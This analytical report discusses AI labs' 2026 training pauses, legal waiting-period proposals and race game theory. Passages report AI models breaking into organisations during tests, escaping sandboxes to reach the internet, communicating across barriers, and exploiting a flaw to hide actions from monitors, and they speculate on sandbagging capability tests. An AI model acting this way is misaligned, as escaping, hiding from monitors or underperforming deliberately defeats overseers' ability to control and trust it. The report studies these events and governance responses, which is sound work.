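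Smaller training runs and tests continued, and OpenAI needed some of them to learn how the models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked. A complete halt would have prevented this, much as stopping the reconnaissance flights would have kept Kennedy from learning about the launch sites.

OpenAI used the time mostly to build defences. It put stronger barriers around any program that ran code written by a model, and cut riskier work off from the internet. It also extended its monitoring, which had covered its internal agents and main RL runs but not every run in which a model used tools. Under the new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. Staff should get an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something worrying. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a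 serious alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity.

The largest run could restart once these requirements were in place. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. OpenAI both wrote the requirements and judged whether it had met them.

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not say how much the pause cost. The only figure it gave was for monitoring, which adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI will continue the monitoring after the pause, so some of the added research cost will be lasting.

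OpenAI also published some evidence that its newer model, Astra, behaved better. It simulated the test that had led to the July break-ins, gave models the hardest tasks, and included surrounding systems that they could attack as a shortcut. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach those systems in 56 per cent of the tests when its production safeguards were off, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test itself, and the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the pause. OpenAI attributes Astra's behaviour to several long-running lines of work on alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend.

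### Eleven days in September

Despite the summer's work, there was another escape in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and paused RL and the internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that both resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause therefore started on 20 September, just over three weeks after OpenAI had restarted its largest run.

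During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found services that OpenAI had misconfigured and previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Some of these weaknesses let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found ways to communicate across barriers that should have kept them apart. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down. It then restarted training.

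One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Its developers had fixed the error in their source code in February, before anyone knew that it created a security risk, but they had not released a new version. OpenAI's discovery led them to release one, which protected many organisations with no connection to AI.

Attacking the barriers was a better use of a pause than a review of written procedures would have been, because it directly tests whether they hold. The results also cast doubt on OpenAI's decision to restart in August. OpenAI had tested its defences then too, and had named isolation from the internet as one of its main improvements, yet weeks later its own agents could still get out. Either the earlier testing was too weak or OpenAI had not finished applying the new rules when it resumed. Its August account says it had "started implementing" the stronger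 security requirements, which suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

The later testing also did not show that the barriers were secure. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. A more difficult route may still exist, and the models will get better at finding one.

OpenAI also halted the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI could fix the security of its clusters in days, and it restarted training on 1 October. That did not settle whether GPT-6.1 Astra was fit for public release, because the concern was that the model itself acted without authorisation.

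In a statement of 30 November, OpenAI wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but it did not estimate the loss.

### Anthropic's summer halt and its delayed training run

Anthropic had incidents too, disclosing on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations during tests. Its staff had found the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs. On 31 August, the company reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of tasks and tools with which a model practises. The pause did not cover lower-risk environments, so much of the training could continue.

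In mid-August, however, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two statements are compatible if Anthropic saw the halt as a repair to part of its training rather than a slowdown. But anyone comparing the two companies that month would have thought that only OpenAI had stopped anything.

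The longer delay came in the autumn, when Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027, at least six weeks later. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reprints the explanation that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 30 November. He wrote that Anthropic had decided the next generation of models required higher standards of alignment and security than it could then meet, and that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the delay.

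Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in a prospectus filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, the company disclosed that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". The stated aim was to protect the weights against theft. The November essay added alignment as a reason.

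Protecting a model's weights is a good reason to wait before pretraining, because they are worth stealing from the first weeks of training and a theft is permanent. Alignment is a less obvious reason, because developers do much of that work after pretraining. But Anthropic was reviewing its pretraining data, according to *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a report on the Japanese news site Mynavi News. Changing the data after pretraining would mean repeating the most expensive part of the work.

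Small-scale research continued during the delay. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams for RL, pretraining and running models, to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. It began to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It was also replacing outside software with its own wherever it could, to give thieves fewer ways in. Claude had made writing the replacements much faster. When investors read this in the essay, the share prices of the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell.

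Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. Freedom Bunker reports that the pause will last until the company is better at detecting misuse. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had already held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. Anthropic still released products it had already prepared in the autumn, including Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

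Anthropic set an earliest end for its delay to pretraining but no latest one. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security and safety by January. This condition is better than a date alone, which would end the delay whether or not the work was done, but only Anthropic can judge whether it has been met.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over Chinese ones is seldom more than six to 12 months. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also quotes him on "costly delays". The delay looks much smaller beside the aims he set out in September. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his hope that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two"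 before models became critically capable. Six weeks is about a ninth of a year.

Anthropic's share price can't show how much the delay cost. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But the index company MSCI was adding them to its global indexes at the close that day, which forced index funds to buy them.

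### A fortnight before a new model helps to build the next

Anthropic announced a trigger rule at the same time. When it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research meant to make future models more capable. The wait gives human researchers time to study the new model before its work affects the next one. During the wait, staff may use the model for safety, security and alignment research once they have confirmed that it is safe to use inside the company. Amodei described the rule as an experiment and a first step towards a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors.

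The rule delays only the extra contribution of the newest model. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, and the older versions can go on writing it for those two weeks. The rule therefore slows research most when the new model is much better than the last one, which is also when there is most to find out.

To apply the rule, Anthropic also has to decide whether a model advances the frontier and whether a piece of research is about safety or capability. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as both. Anyone can see whether a stock index has fallen 7 per cent, but Anthropic's staff will have to make a judgement each time. They also have to decide what counts as the end of training. If researchers can use a nearly finished version before that point, they will lose much less than 14 days.

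### What the rivals did meanwhile

Both companies held back some reinforcement learning in the summer. In the autumn, each paused training while the other was free to continue.

| When | What stopped | What a rival did |
|---|---|---|
| July and August | Parts of OpenAI's RL, with the largest run held until 28 August | Anthropic said that it had no need to slow down, though it paused some RL environments that summer |
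| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI's RL and internal use of frontier models | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | Anthropic's next pretraining run | OpenAI could train its frontier models, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon |

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents by the research firm Artificial Analysis. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Google also reported that month that Gemini had hacked into three companies during a test in May, so it had a reason to pause similar to OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

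These releases don't show that the pauses allowed Google to catch up. Training a model takes months, so Google must have started work on Gemini 4 well before Anthropic delayed its pretraining. Any advantage Google gained from the delay would appear in models released in 2027.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic lost much ground to the other. OpenAI stopped RL on its leading models for 25 days in all, two weeks in the summer and 11 days in September, and held its largest run for longer. Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least 42 days. The lengths aren't directly comparable, because stopping RL and delaying pretraining set a company back by different amounts. But RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, judged that OpenAI's safety problems that autumn had slowed it about as much as Anthropic was slowing itself. If he is right, the gap between the two companies hardly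 changed, and any ground they lost was to Google and the Chinese developers.

Neither company made its pause depend on a rival's. Amodei has said that he opposes stopping AI development altogether, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from AI, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A short pause by one company fits this position, since the company can limit its losses by choosing when to resume. For the same reason, the pause will probably end before the losses become serious, whether or not the safety work is finished.

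### Can anybody outside check?

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay happened. Outsiders never saw the original November schedule and will not see pretraining begin. Anthropic is the only source for both dates, and it alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough.

Archimedes, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suggested how a pause could take place without slowing a company down. Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be ready to use its computing power for their reinforcement learning, so the gap before the next pretraining run would have come anyway. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the suspicion is hard to rule out because developers alternate between such stages and don't publish their schedules.

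There are some reasons to believe the company. Tech Trenches, though critical, accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Another commenter, Jacob Young, thought an employee would expose the company if it used the announcement as cover for racing ahead. The staff transfers make that more likely, since well over 100 people know whether they have changed jobs. These arguments support the claim that Anthropic delayed a training run, but they offer little evidence about whether six weeks was long enough or whether the work done in that time was any good.

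OpenAI's September pause had the same weakness. The company resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce this until about three weeks later. In the banking crisis of 1933, government examiners decided which banks could reopen, and depositors seem to have relied on their judgement. In 2026 each AI company was like a bank that closed itself, examined its own books and declared itself sound.

The main reply to this criticism is to let independent evaluators work inside the companies. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that each frontier developer give a team of outsiders ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.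 OpenAI has made the same commitment.

Outsiders with good access can find important information. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. METR and another group, Redwood Research, also found several new weaknesses in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes when they reported on 22 October. By then, OpenAI had been training its frontier models again for three weeks.

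The access may also be narrower than the companies promised. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a newsletter post by thezvi that welcomes the commitment, argues that the companies are not providing everything an employee would see, because they have intellectual property to protect and full access is expensive and annoying for them. This is a particular problem for checking a pause. To confirm that Anthropic delayed its pretraining, an evaluator would need to see its training schedule and chip use, which are among the things a company most wants to hide from rivals.

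The company still decides when the pause ends, even if an evaluator sees all this. So far, an evaluator who disagreed could only say so. Even this would help, because a company that resumed against its evaluators' published advice would have to explain why. thezvi raises a similar objection to Amodei's promise to stop if safe development proved impossible. He sees no explanation of why Amodei expects to recognise that point, or why Anthropic would then stop.

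OpenAI complained in its statement of 30 November that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. It therefore published its models' progress over time in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A lower score is better, and OpenAI calls perplexity the closest approximation it has to a model's IQ. If every developer published the same measure, outsiders could compare how fast they were advancing, and a company that slowed down could see whether its rivals had too.

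This would require the companies to use the same hidden text and report promptly, and someone outside them to run the test. The measure would also detect some pauses better than others, because perplexity mostly reflects what a model learned in pretraining. A long delay like Anthropic's could show up as a gap between scores. But RL can make a model much better at solving problems without making it much better at predicting text. Both of OpenAI's own pauses stopped RL, so perplexity scores might have shown little trace of either.

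## Proposals for a legal waiting period in AI development

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each chose when to stop and restart work, but neither could make a rival do the same. On 30 November both companies published proposals for rules that would bind every frontier developer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a waiting period, a set time during which developers could not use a new frontier model to make its successors more capable. OpenAI proposed capability thresholds that a developer could pass only after showing that its safeguards work. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, had published four other options in August.

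### Sixty to ninety days

Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree. At the low end, AI companies have for years used models to filter data and make their chips calculate faster. The high end is full recursive self-improvement, with no human taking part. He thinks no company should attempt this, and offers the waiting period as a way to set a limit short of it.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes a proposal for a legal waiting period. The wait would start at 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. It would apply to any frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones. Only work that makes future models more capable would have to wait, so a developer could use the new model for safety research immediately, as Anthropic does in its own 14-day trial.

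A simplified example shows how the wait slows the loop. Suppose a developer has just finished Model 1, and each model doubles the speed of research. Without a wait, Model 2 takes 180 days to build, Model 3 takes 90, Model 4 takes 45, and so on. With a 90-day wait, researchers spend the first 90 days using the model before Model 1. They work at half the speed, so they complete only 45 days' worth of work. Model 1 helps with the other 135, and they finish Model 2 on day 225.

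| Model | Day finished with no wait | Day finished with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 225 |
| 3 | 270 | 360 |
| 4 | 315 | 450 |
| 5 | 338 | 495 |
| 6 | 349 | 540 |

If the older model supports research at speed a and the newer one at speed b, a wait of w days delays the next model by w(1 − a/b) days, as long as the next model takes longer than the wait to build. A 90-day wait therefore causes a delay of 45 days if the newer model doubles research speed, and about 8 days if it speeds up research by only 10 per cent.

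The example also shows how a fixed wait can fail. By day 540, when the wait for Model 4 ends, Model 5 has existed for 45 days and Model 6 is ready. People would be studying three models at once, each harder to understand than the last. This is a good reason to let an agency lengthen the wait. Real research needs chips and long experiments, so the intervals between models would probably shrink more slowly than in the table.

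Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a reactor, according to Freedom Bunker. Each atom that splits releases neutrons that split more atoms, and a control rod absorbs some of those neutrons so the reaction continues without running away. The wait similarly removes part of what each model would contribute to the next. But reactor operators measure the reaction continuously and can push in the rods within seconds, while an agency would have to notice that the intervals between models were shrinking and then change a rule.

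The law would also have to define "significantly greater". A developer could finish a series of models, each slightly better than the last, and argue that none of them had to wait. Congress could prevent this by requiring each new model to be compared with the last one that completed the full waiting period.

Amodei's other four principles would support the wait. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises them and notes that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, not only before release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block training as well as sales. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors do. A developer could not train or deploy a model beyond certain capability thresholds without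 matching gains in safety and security. In June, Amodei had mainly asked for mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's statement of 30 November sets out two principles. The first is that society should limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and raise the limit as safety techniques and human abilities improve. OpenAI argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The second principle is that a developer should pass each capability threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards.

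For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on monitorability, roughly how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. It chose this because its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. In the statement, OpenAI gives no value for the threshold and does not say who would judge whether a company had met the conditions.

A waiting period ends on a set date unless the agency extends it, even if researchers have found something alarming. With a threshold, a developer waits until it passes a test, so one with good safeguards might not have to wait at all, while another might wait for years. Amodei's proposals combine the two approaches, as Singapore's extended lockdown did, because his fifth principle is a set of thresholds.

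OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. A language model reads a text in small pieces called tokens, often words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gives the tokens that actually follow the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, the same uncertainty as a choice among eight equally likely answers. This makes perplexity useful for comparing successive models from one developer, provided they use the same set of tokens and are tested on the same text.

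Companies divide text into tokens differently, though, which can change the score even if their models predict the text equally well. Suppose two models each give a text a log-probability of −400,000. If the first company divides the text into 200,000 tokens, its model's perplexity is exp(2), or 7.4. If the second uses 250,000 tokens, its model's perplexity is exp(1.6), or 5.0, which looks much better. An inspector could correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens.

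Other problems are harder to correct. A company would score better if it trained on more text like the test, or if its training data happened to include the test itself. Perplexity can also miss much of what reinforcement learning adds. Developers usually want high scores, but a developer close to the threshold would benefit from making its model look less capable. It could adjust the finished model to predict ordinary text badly while still writing excellent code. Testers would therefore need the version from before those adjustments, along with other tests that are harder to fail on purpose.

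### Four options from the AI Futures Project

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded to the letter with options for the United States alone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues spent about a week on these options and called them tentative.

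The first proposal is a temporary halt to improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute (their chips and the power and data centres that run them) to serve outside customers, which would stop training without interrupting service. Lifland and colleagues see this as a stopgap until the government can allow some training again.

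The second option sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 per cent for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so they would have little reason to use it for valuable capability research that their rivals could read. Nobody would therefore have to decide whether a particular project counted as safety or capability research. The government would measure the models' capabilities and adjust the shares.

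The third option limits how capable a model companies may use to automate AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This lag is about three times as long as Amodei's upper figure. They argue that it would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its aims. They recommend choosing either the compute shares or the lag.

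The fourth option, which they think would be best if the government could run it well, caps risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate how much danger each company was creating, and the government might require each company to keep its risk of causing an existential catastrophe below, say, 1 per cent a month. Even at that limit, the risk would add up to about 11 per cent over a year. Companies would gain from using safer but less efficient methods, and could move faster when they had good evidence of safety. But the assessments would be subjective, and a malicious or incompetent government could misuse them.

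The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes a conditional version of pacing. Officials would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are dangerous, and at what level. A company would have an incentive to move compute and staff elsewhere, for instance into applications of existing AI, only if it passed that level. This is close to a trigger rule, though somebody would still have to judge whether the company had reached the level.

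### What an inspector would have to see

All these proposals depend on information that AI companies hold and outsiders don't. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists claims that inspectors might want to check, including claims about the properties of a training run, test results, how people use a model after training, and the amount of compute involved. The proposals require different parts of this information.

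| Proposal | What an inspector would check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary halt | What every large group of chips is running | Some training looks like serving customers |
| Minimum compute shares | The same, plus the published safety work and the models' capabilities | A friendly customer could buy the output to train a model |
| Nine-month lag | When each model finished training, and which models researchers use | Deciding which uses count as AI research |
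| Cap on assessed risk | Tests, security, safeguards and internal use | The result is an estimate |
| Amodei's waiting period | The same as for the lag, plus how much better the new model is | Separating safety research from capability research |
| OpenAI's thresholds | Scores on a hidden text, and evidence that people can monitor the model | A developer may want a low score |

A halt is the easiest restriction to check because an inspector only has to find forbidden work, not measure how much there is. But much of the computing in reinforcement learning consists of a model producing answers, and chips do the same kind of computation when a model serves the public. To tell the two apart, an inspector would have to trace the requests back to real customers.

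A waiting period or a lag requires closer access, because the inspector needs logs of which model wrote a given piece of code and has to judge what the code is for. Lifland and colleagues note that the cap on risk requires auditors to recognise when companies are using AI to automate AI research, and the lag has the same difficulty. The inspector's work would be much easier if the developer kept its newest model on separate, restricted machines for the whole period.

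Lifland and colleagues believe that the US government could already order companies to slow down, with little preparation. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog disputed this, because no existing law explicitly mentions compute shares, frontier training runs or capability caps. The president would probably have to rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) or the Defense Production Act, and nobody has used either to pace a technology. The Supreme Court has also ruled, six to three, that IEEPA does not authorise peacetime tariffs. If the commenter is right, a durable rule would need an act of Congress.

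### Rivals abroad

Critics of a legal wait argue that China would catch up while American companies held back. Amodei himself estimates that the American lead is seldom more than six to 12 months. If each generation were delayed by 45 days, as in the first steps of the example, four generations would use up a six-month lead, assuming Chinese developers had no delays.

If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers might lose time too, because they learn partly from American models, by training on their answers or copying their methods. Lifland and colleagues argue that slower American progress would leave them with less capable models to learn from or steal. mtslive, in *America First*, makes a similar case about freely downloadable models from other countries, based on one researcher's rough estimate of why they lag the frontier by only months. The newsletter's author does not know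 how confident the researcher was. Both arguments also imply that a follower dependent on the leader slows down when the leader does, but can still use the time to close the gap.

Amodei's main answer is to protect the lead by other means. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and stop Chinese users from renting American data centres remotely. He also wants companies to better protect their models' weights and research secrets. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) had argued in May that access to chips was the most important factor in the competition. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips, has opposed Amodei on China all year.

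Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow". China expects to need about ten years to catch up on chips, and accepts that its models may lag while it concentrates on applications. If so, a delay of a few months matters less than the difference in chips. thezvi also thinks Amodei understates the American lead, and doubts that China would go on to push the frontier much further by itself. These are American readings of Chinese intentions, and China could change its strategy if it saw a chance to lead.

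### Who would write and enforce the rules

Critics include Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who argued in a response reported by Freedom Bunker that rules for companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and then shut others out. Amodei would exempt developers far from the frontier, but a newcomer would face the rules just as it became a serious competitor. Mandatory tests and audits cost a small company proportionately more than a large one.

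A waiting period would hold back the developer with the best new model the most, because that developer would have to wait to use a model better than any its rivals have. A company catching up might not have to wait at all if its model was no better than those already in use. The rule would therefore burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals, although the two larger companies could afford the audits more easily.

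Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, objects that Anthropic and its associates have funded much of the AI safety field, so supposedly independent evaluators might be the company's friends. Funding and personal ties don't prove the plan for control that the piece alleges, but the conflict of interest is a reasonable concern. Congress could reduce it by having a public agency choose and pay the evaluators. The examiners who sorted American banks in 1933 were public officials.

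Le Pogam calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure, because Amodei writes at length about making AI behave but not about making officials behave. Fixed rules limit abuse by officials better than broad discretion, so an official has less room to punish a company under a 90-day wait than under a cap on assessed risk. But the power to extend the wait "substantially" restores some of that discretion, unless the law also sets a maximum or lets companies appeal.

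An agency may also be too weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined an earlier OpenAI blueprint, under which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test models before release. The center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore constrain developers only to the extent that the center had enough staff and tools to keep up. The waiting period has the advantage that the delay happens even if the agency does nothing, but an overworked agency would still be unable to use the time well or decide whether to extend it.

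Competition law explains why the companies want the government involved. If rivals agreed to develop their products more slowly, American courts might treat the agreement as an illegal limit on competition. In his September essay, quoted in The Indian Express, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". A law that imposed the same wait on everyone would remove most of the problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal. It would not protect side agreements about prices or release dates.

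### The case that 90 days is far too little

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks Amodei's steps are hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI beyond human control and that all progress stops during each wait. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day waits would then delay the loss of control by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop the car.

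By the same calculation, the proposed law gives 360 to 540 days, or 180 to 270 if older models keep working during the wait, as in the first steps of the example. Only the first range reaches the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. Häggström acknowledges that the legal wait is longer, but objects that Amodei will not adopt it unless competitors are guaranteed to do the same. He believes that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever its rivals do.

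The disagreement is partly about what people can learn between generations. If researchers can find problems in each model and fix them before the next, a series of short waits is useful, and stopping would end the learning early. If the dangerous generation may look harmless until it is too late, a 90-day inspection may find nothing, and longer waits would help little. In his newsletter, thezvi asks Amodei whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every country and company. His answer would show how much of his opposition to stopping is about China.

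*As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would go further and permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. A permanent ban needs no exit condition, but the bill would still have to define superintelligence precisely enough for an inspector to recognise it before a company built it.

### Washington and Beijing

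President Trump opposes strict rules. InfoCom reports that he has argued for milder ones by citing the risk that China will catch up, and has played down wider worries about AI. His administration's main step is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. Amodei welcomes the accord because it recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators, but argues that a single company breaking its promises could endanger the public.

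Congress may be more receptive. Parekh notes in a follow-up that Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 after winning the midterm elections. To enact a bill, they would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto. The companies also disagree with some legislators over how much a federal law should displace state laws. Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* asks Congress to build a national framework on what California, New York and Illinois have already agreed on.

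During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on a continuing dialogue, which the United States calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune. China has promoted international AI governance for some time, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Neither the incident channel nor the dialogue limits what either country may build, but they could make it easier to agree on a limit later, much as an emergency telephone line makes it easier to end a crisis without preventing one.

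### When two governments would both pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, uses game theory to show that whether governments would do better by racing depends on how bad they think losing control of AI would be. Opponents of a mutual pause often assume that each government would do better by racing, whatever the other did.

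In the model, two countries are trying to build artificial superintelligence, and each either races or pauses. A country that races is faster, but if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that harms both. A country that pauses puts safety first, and if it wins there is no such risk. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The loser therefore gets nothing when W = 1 and as much as the winner when W = 0. The harm from a catastrophe is C, in the same units.

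Suppose the countries are level and W is 1. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so pausing is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to about 82 per cent, and racing is worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C).

Racing benefits a country while C is below about 1.59. Above that, the extra chance of winning is not worth the extra danger, and neither country gains by breaking a mutual pause, which game theorists call a stable outcome.

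Even if a mutual pause would be stable, it may not happen. A country that expects the other to race fears losing everything, and at parity it will race too unless C exceeds 8.86. When C is between the two figures, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, so the result depends on whether each country trusts the other. Inspections would be most useful in this range, because a government that could see its rival pausing would have a reason to pause too.

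The thresholds change when one country is ahead. The table gives the values of C that produce each outcome, worked out from the paper's formulas for W = 1.

| Leader's chance of winning if both pause | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.59 | Never | 1.59 to 8.86 | Above 8.86 |
| 73% | Below 2.79 | Never | 2.79 to 4.31 | Above 4.31 |
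| 88% | Below 1.35 | 1.35 to 3.56 | Never | Above 3.56 |

A front-runner with a big lead can pause even if its rival races, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard is harder to persuade, because it is unlikely to win if it pauses, and racing multiplies its small chance several times. Its racing adds only a little to the risk of catastrophe, since it will probably lose even then. This complicates Amodei's plan to tighten chip controls while seeking cooperation with China. A larger American lead would make it safer for the United States to slow down, but it would give China more reason to race.

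A smaller winner's advantage (W) makes a pause easier to sustain. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the threshold for a stable pause at parity falls from 1.59 to 0.81, because the loser still shares in the benefits. A promise to share the gains from AI would therefore help, if the other country believed it.

Uncertainty has a similar effect. Roussel and colleagues use σ to represent uncertainty about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence. When they double it from 0.1 to 0.2, the threshold at parity falls to 0.76, because going faster then adds less to the chance of winning. But one country always wins in their equations, so σ measures how much speed affects who wins and leaves out the possibility that nobody can build the technology. Including that possibility might weaken the case for a pause as well as the case for a race, since there would be less danger to avoid.

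The values of C that governments hold are unknown. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is growing, and cite open letters, polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office, and it shows concern more than willingness to give up an advantage. The threshold also depends on the assumed 15 per cent risk from racing. If a government thought the risk was only 5 per cent, the threshold at parity would rise to about 2.9.

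The model also assumes that both countries go on to build superintelligence after a pause, and that whichever wins does so with no risk of catastrophe. If pausing reduced the risk only from 15 to 10 per cent, and racing gave a correspondingly smaller gain in speed, the threshold at parity would rise from 1.59 to about 2.5. Governments would then need to fear a catastrophe much more before they agreed to wait.

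## What a pause would buy during a fast AI takeoff

In the game Roussel and colleagues analysed, a country that pauses and still wins runs no risk of catastrophe. In practice, a pause lowers the danger only if people learn something useful from it, and they can lose part of the gain by restarting too fast. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to quantify both effects.

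### Two kinds of danger

Gan uses "catastrophe" to mean an irreversible loss of human control over AI. He divides the danger into two kinds, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State hazard is the danger of having an AI model of a given capability in use. It builds up over time because the model has more chances to act against its developer's intentions. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability rises, not on how long the rise takes. A pause stops step hazard, but state hazard keeps building up while existing models remain in use.

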